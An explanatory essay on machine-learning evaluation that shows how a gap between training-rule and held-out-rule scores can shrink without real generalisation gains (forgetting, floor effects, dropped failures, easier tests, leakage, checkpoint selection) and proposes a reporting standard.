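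Competitions deal with the problem by keeping a second hidden set for the final ranking. In the 2025 ARC Prize, entrants saw a running score on the semi-private puzzles, and the final ranking used the fully private ones. The size of the 2026 contests shows why this is needed. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries.

The running table of scores is called the "public leaderboard" even when the problems are hidden, which can confuse readers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. That is not necessarily a score on the 25 public games. Another team, Tufa Labs, won the competition with 72.56%, and comparing the two scores would not give a public-private difference.

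Benchmark builders can also replace a test set once repeated use has made it less secret. Ning and colleagues designed their game generator so they can periodically replace the private WITNESS games, and the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. New problems are secret but may be easier or harder than the old ones, so evaluators need to run some older models on the new set before comparing its scores with earlier results.

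## When does the gap narrow without any gain on held-out rules?

The gap narrows whenever T falls relative to H, whether or not H rises, because its change is

ΔG = ΔT − ΔH.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the training rules and 40% on the held-out rules, a gap of 50 points. Its developer releases a new version and reports that the gap has halved. Any of these results would make the report true:

| Version | T | H | Gap | ΔT | ΔH |
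|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 40% | 50 points | | |
| New, better at unseen rules | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 0 | +25 |
| New, worse at practised rules | 65% | 40% | 25 points | −25 | 0 |
| New, worse at both | 60% | 35% | 25 points | −30 | −5 |

Only the version that scores 90% and 65% has gained anything on held-out rules.

This problem also arises in practice, not just in the arithmetic. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) studied hundreds of transformers, including 360 that they trained to translate. Models with a smaller gap between training and test performance often had higher test error. The gap can also widen while results on unfamiliar data improve. In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), a new training method did better than an older one on unfamiliar data in every comparison,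 but the gap widened on two of seven benchmarks because results on familiar data improved even more.

### Lower scores on the training rules

Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that during RLVR, models lose the ability to solve some problems they used to solve, and that the average score can hide this. If a model starts solving 15 problems in a hundred and stops solving 15 others, T does not change. If it starts solving 15 and stops solving 40, T drops by 25 points, and so does the gap if H stays the same. To detect forgetting, an evaluator can test each version of the model on the same problems and count how many answers changed from right to wrong.

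Image classification offers an extreme example of a small gap with low accuracy. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) trained some classifiers on 1.3 million generated pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. These classifiers scored only about 30% on ImageNet but did almost as well on sketches and other unusual pictures, so the gap was small. Their effective robustness averaged 35.6 points over four such collections, compared with 8.6 for more accurate classifiers trained on both photographs and generated pictures.

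One of the four figures, 49.9 points on a collection called ObjectNet, shows what went wrong. Effective robustness is H minus the score that a fitted line predicts, so either the classifiers scored at least 49.9% on ObjectNet or the line predicted a score below zero. Since their accuracy was poor on all the collections, the line almost certainly predicted a score below zero, which is impossible. It had been fitted to ordinary classifiers, none of which scored anywhere near as low as 30%.

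Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can also lower T. One common form, weight decay, shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with different amounts of weight decay. More weight decay reduced overfitting, but one of their billion-parameter models predicted new text best at a setting of 0.6, and a setting of 10 made some other models much worse. With enough weight decay, a model learns so little that it scores almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar data.

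Moderate regularisation can improve held-out accuracy. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) gave small transformers an item and two symbols, each standing for a fixed permutation of 16 items. The network had to apply both permutations in turn. Ali trained on 45 pairs of symbols and held out 19. Without weight decay, accuracy on the held-out pairs was 13–17%. A moderate amount raised it to as much as 90%, and larger amounts returned it to chance in most set-ups. Timing also mattered. Applying weight decay during one quarter of training gave 74–93% accuracy when that quarter fell in the middle of the run, but about 15% when it was the first or last quarter.

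*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a full-size language model, Qwen3-32B, trained to follow instructions about how to reason. Regularisation raised the model's accuracy on unseen instructions from 30% to 68.4%, and its accuracy on prompts from outside the training domain from 94% to 96.6%. If the second pair of scores stands in for T, the gap fell from 64 points to about 28, entirely because H rose. The unseen instructions were of only three kinds, so the size of the gain on other instructions is uncertain.

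Training can also lower both scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tuned the Olmo 3 model on heavily reworded copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The model scored 36.9% before the tuning. Afterward, it scored 28.0% on the half it was tuned on and 28.4% on the other, a gap of almost zero.

Some of a fall in T may be healthy, because a shortcut can raise T above what the intended rule could achieve. In an example from *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for data recorded over time, a model scores 10% on a new source of data against a reference score of 85%. The gap is 75 points, but no predictor that works across all the sources could exceed 75% on this one, so no such predictor could close the last 10 points. A model that gives up such a shortcut should lose some T, so it is important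 to check whether H rises in return.

Developers can miss a fall in T if they measure the two scores on different models. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found this problem in research on VQA-CP, a visual question-answering benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and test. Almost all the studies measured accuracy on familiar data with a second copy of the model, retrained on another dataset. When the researchers tested the original models on familiar data, accuracy dropped significantly.

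### Scores near the floor

If a model scores very low on the training rules, its score on the held-out rules can't be much lower. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, tuned three small models on puzzles from about 200 generators, each of which makes many versions of one coloured-grid puzzle. In the table, T is the score on new puzzles from the same generators, and H is the best score any checkpoint reached on the original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles.

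| Model | T | H | Gap | Relative gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 3.5% | 50.9 points | 94% | 3.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.8% | 2.75% | 30.1 points | 92% | 2.8 |
| T5Gemma | 21.1% | 2.0% | 19.1 points | 91% | 2.6 |

The weakest model has the smallest gap on every scale, so choosing another formula does not help. Each of the 400 ARC-AGI puzzles is worth 0.25% of the score, so the best and worst models in the table differ by six puzzles. A later T5Gemma checkpoint solved only one. H is nearly the same for all three models, so differences in the gap mostly reflect differences in T. Nishat and colleagues also point out that the ARC-AGI puzzles are harder than the generated ones.

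On a test with two options, a model that scores 52% on the training rules and 50% on the held-out rules has a gap of only two points because it is close to guessing on both. The renaming test has the same weakness, since Olmo 3 7B gave no shortcuts but also solved few problems. Before interpreting a gap, an evaluator should check that T is well above both the guessing score and the baseline model's score. If H is no better than guessing for every model, the test needs some easier held-out rules.

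### Answers left out of the average

Several of these problems appear together in the results of *ABD*, in which a model has to define the exceptions to a general rule. In plain words, the rule might be "any object that points to a red object is heavy, unless it is an exception". The model sees several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects each and writes one formula for the exceptions. The formula is valid if the rule holds for all the other objects in every world.

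A formula that marks everything as an exception is always valid, so the benchmark also counts excess exceptions, meaning those in each world beyond the minimum needed to repair the rule. A solver calculates this minimum separately for each world, so a single formula that covers every world may be unable to reach it.

The benchmark then applies the same formula to five new worlds from the same generator. These worlds test the same problem rather than new rules, so the second score is not H as used here. It measures whether the formula works beyond its original examples, as new trains would for a train rule. Comparing the two scores can still mislead in the same ways.

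| Model | Valid on the given worlds | Valid on new worlds | Drop | Rise in excess exceptions, surviving formulas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 60.4 points | +0.56 |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 36.6 points | +0.97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 13.0 points | +0.94 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 6.7 points | +0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 0.8 points | +0.99 |

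GPT-5.4 ranks first of the study's 11 models for generalisation in the last column, which averages only over formulas that are valid on both sets of worlds. Most of GPT-5.4's formulas failed on the new worlds, and the average leaves these out instead of counting them against the model.

Formulas that marked more exceptions on the given worlds were evidently more likely to stay valid on the new ones. GPT-5.4's valid formulas averaged 0.42 excess exceptions on the given worlds, and those that stayed valid on the new worlds averaged 1.37 there. If that was a rise of only 0.56, they must have started at about 0.8, nearly twice the average for all the model's valid formulas.

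The mix of problems also matters. The benchmark has three versions. In one, the model knows every fact about the worlds. In the other two, some facts are missing, and the formula must work for at least one way of filling them in or, in the strictest version, for every way. Excess exceptions barely rose for most models in the strictest version, but typically rose by about one per world in the other two. About 36% of GPT-5.4's surviving formulas came from the strictest version, compared with 23% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. With Grok's mix of problems, GPT-5.4's rise would have been about 0.65, so roughly a quarter of its lead over Grok comes from the mix of problems its surviving formulas came from.

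GPT-5.4's formulas were also long, averaging 66 symbols compared with 11 for Grok's. Across the models, formulas longer than the generator's own had a smaller rise in excess exceptions than the other formulas, 0.52 against 0.95. But only 28% of the longer formulas stayed valid on new worlds, compared with 85% of the others. As in INDUCTION, long formulas can split the evidence into special cases, which here keeps the number of exceptions low until the worlds change.

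One way to count the failures is to give each failed formula the score of a formula that calls everything an exception. In a world of ten objects that needs two exceptions, that is eight too many. If every failure costs eight, the averages become:

| Model | Given worlds | New worlds | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

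The penalty of eight is a rough choice, but with failures counted this way, GPT-5.4 no longer looks better than Grok. GPT-4o now has the smallest rise because it had failed on most problems from the start. Counting failures corrects the average but not this floor effect, so the models should still be compared by their scores on new worlds. Grok has the best score of the three there. It also has the highest validity on new worlds of all 11 models, although its drop of 13 points is larger than those of Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-4o.

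Any test that drops unreadable answers, timeouts or refusals can produce the same distortion. The number of answers behind each average will reveal it.

### Easier held-out problems

Even H can be misleading, because it can rise when the test becomes easier. The new worlds in *ABD* are easier than the given ones in one respect. When the generator builds the given worlds, it searches for simple wrong formulas that fit them all and adds worlds that break those formulas, but it does not do this for the new worlds.

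A formula also has to work on fewer new worlds than given ones. In the version where the model knows every fact, the average is nine given worlds and only five new ones. If a formula had an independent 75% chance of working on each world, it would pass all nine about 8% of the time and all five about 24% of the time. GPT-4o's validity in this version rose from 9% on the given worlds to 17% on the new ones, but this negative gap is not evidence of good generalisation.

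Nishat and colleagues found a negative gap when they changed the grid size but kept the puzzle rules the same. After training on large grids, T5Gemma solved 33.9% of new puzzles with large grids and 45% of those with small ones. After training on small grids, it solved 64.4% with small grids and only 5.9% with large ones. Qwen3-1.7B's gap was 44.2 points when it was trained on small grids and tested on large ones, and 13.6 points when the sizes were swapped. A developer who made that swap could report that the gap had fallen by more than two thirds and that H had risen from 24.3% to 51.4%.

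*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a way to separate the causes when a model's result changes between an old test S and a new test S′. Let D and D′ be the sources from which the two tests come, and let L be the model's average loss. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The term L_S − L_D is the effect of adapting the model to the old test, for example by repeatedly choosing whichever version did best on it. L_D − L_D′ is the effect of changing the source of the problems, including any change in difficulty. L_D′ − L_S′ is the chance error from testing on a limited number of new problems. Nobody can observe L_D or L_D′ directly, but running the unchanged baseline model on both tests gives an estimate of the change in difficulty. If the baseline's score also rises by 20 points, the change in difficulty is enough to explain a 20-point rise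 in the trained model's H.

### Leaked material

If problems from the held-out rules get into the training data, H rises towards T and the gap closes, even if the model is no better at any other new rule. The result can look convincing. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy was then 87.9% on the items it had seen and 87.3% on the other half, up from 66.0%, which left a gap of 0.6 points.

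The model's accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, went from 28.3% to 27.7%, so the scores above may not mean that it had learned to reason about such stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", where a gain reaches new items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence is weaker than it looks because guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective, and a test that a model can hardly do may not show a modest improvement. The pattern did not hold for MBPP, a programming benchmark. Reworded copies of its items raised accuracy on its unseen half by 7.2 points and on a different programming benchmark by 11.7.

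Even a small amount of leaked material can raise scores. In another experiment, the researchers tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the tuning with 500 of those examples replaced by reworded MuSR items. By the end, the second set of models scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR items that had no copies in the training data. None of the standard filtering methods the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data.

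Some rules allow so few distinct problems that leakage is hard to avoid. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that learn the rule behind a set of strings from 10 or 100 examples. For one rule, a million test samples contained only 10 different strings, and nearly 96% of the samples were "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set. On rules like this, the networks' test results stayed close to their training results. When the test strings were mostly new, test results got worse as training went on, so the small gap on restrictive rules came from test strings that repeated the training strings.

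The choice of test strings can hide the same failure. One network had to learn the rule "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's". After 1,000 examples, it had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. It had seen up to 16 a's in training and could still count correctly at 38. But when Well and colleagues tested it on strings with up to 1,000 a's, it failed on every string with more than 38.

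The gap can vanish even when the training and test sets share no problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train some copies of a model on a benchmark's training problems and others directly on its test problems. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter copies scored 74.04% and 74.00% respectively on the test. They conclude that the two sets are too alike for unseen problems to measure generalisation.

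Training on only a tenth of the training problems raised the model's score from 68.8% to 73.64%, so training may mainly have brought out ability that the model already had. In that case, practising the test problems themselves would add little, which could also explain the near-zero gap. Either way, the gap is almost no evidence of how the model would do on new kinds of problem. When Chen and colleagues trained models on one difficulty level at a time, models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones, but this did not show in the overall average.

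To detect leakage, an evaluator can write new rules after training ends, compare their outputs with those of the training rules, and check whether the gain in H reappears. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a related control benchmark on which the model starts well above chance.

### The luckiest of many runs

Developers usually train a model several times, with different settings or random starting points, and save many checkpoints of each run. If they then report the run with the smallest measured gap, that gap will be too small on average, just as the score of a version chosen for scoring highest on a private set will be too high on average. Suppose 20 runs all have a true gap of 30 points, and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 5.6 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 1.87 standard errors too low on average, or about 10 points, so the developer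 will report a gap of about 20 points. The chosen run will tend to have a T that is too low by chance and an H that is too high.

In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because all the runs are tested on the same held-out rules. If 80% of the variance is common to every run, the part that differs between runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the smallest gap is about 5 points too low. But if the 20 held-out rules happen to be easy for this kind of model, the common part of the error will make every run's gap too small.

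*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured how much choosing the best checkpoint raises scores in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers scored 24 sets of results at each run's best checkpoint and again after a fixed amount of training. Scores at the best checkpoint were higher by an average of 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 points for the new one. Selection therefore inflated the scores but did not create the new method's advantage. The researchers note that most papers in the field do not report how checkpoints were chosen.

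One remedy is to choose the checkpoint on problems outside the test sets. *AIPO* (2026) set aside part of the training data, tested every method on it every 10 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best score. Those problems resemble the training problems, so this procedure selects for T. To select for H, a developer needs a second group of held-out rules for the final test, such as Ning and colleagues' private games.

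### What the gap is still good for

A reasonable argument for keeping the gap is that T and H come from the same model, so subtracting one from the other should cancel its general strengths and weaknesses. H depends on general ability as well as on how a model handles new rules, since the model must also read the format, follow instructions and calculate without slips. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the close link between familiar and unfamiliar scores, already described for ImageNet, also holds for satellite and wildlife photographs, so a ranking by H may be largely a ranking by general ability. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast would still lead GPT-4o on new worlds even if both models lost the same share of their performance there.

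Subtracting one score from the other cancels only effects that lower both by the same number of points. Suppose a model that scores 90% and 40% on the two sets starts to miss one in five of the questions it would have answered correctly, whatever the rule. Its scores fall to 72% and 32%, and its gap shrinks from 50 points to 40. The relative gap stays at 56%, so it handles this kind of weakness better, although it fails when scores are near the floor, as the results for the three small models showed. Effective robustness corrects more carefully, but only where the fitted line holds. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially degraded images and for images of tissue samples.

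For a single model before and after training, the baseline scores provide a more direct control. The gap is still useful as a measure of how well T predicts the score on new rules. If T is 90% and the score on new rules is 40%, T is a very poor predictor. If training raises these scores to 98% and 50%, the model has improved by 10 points on new rules, but T is still a very poor predictor.

Even a real rise in H may have little to do with finding rules. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several tuned versions of it. The tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average, but the lead almost vanished once the researchers made the original model equally familiar with the task. So if the baseline has never practised the answer format, ΔH can look like a gain in reasoning when the model has mainly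 learned how to answer.

### A reporting standard

The following list is enough for a reader to tell a real gain from the other ways a gap can narrow:

1. Report T and H for both the baseline model and the trained model. Take both scores from the same checkpoint, and give the guessing score for each set of rules.
2. If the baseline has not practised the answer format, add one that has, without training it on the rules under study.
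3. Give the number of rules as well as the number of problems, and calculate the uncertainty in T, H and ΔH by rule.
4. Count every failure, including invalid, missing and unreadable answers. If an average covers only some of the answers, state how many and show the overall success rate beside it.
5. State how many runs and checkpoints the developer compared and which problems decided the choice.
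6. Run the baseline on any new or revised held-out set, so that readers can see whether the problems became easier.
7. Claim progress on unseen rules only if H rises by more than its uncertainty on fresh rules, which played no part in training or in choosing the model.

Suppose a developer reports that T fell from 80% to 70% while H rose from 38% to 41% on 20 fresh rules. The gap narrowed from 42 points to 29, but 10 of the 13 points come from the fall in T. The standard error for ΔH is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −4 to +10 points, so the developer can't yet claim any progress on unseen rules.
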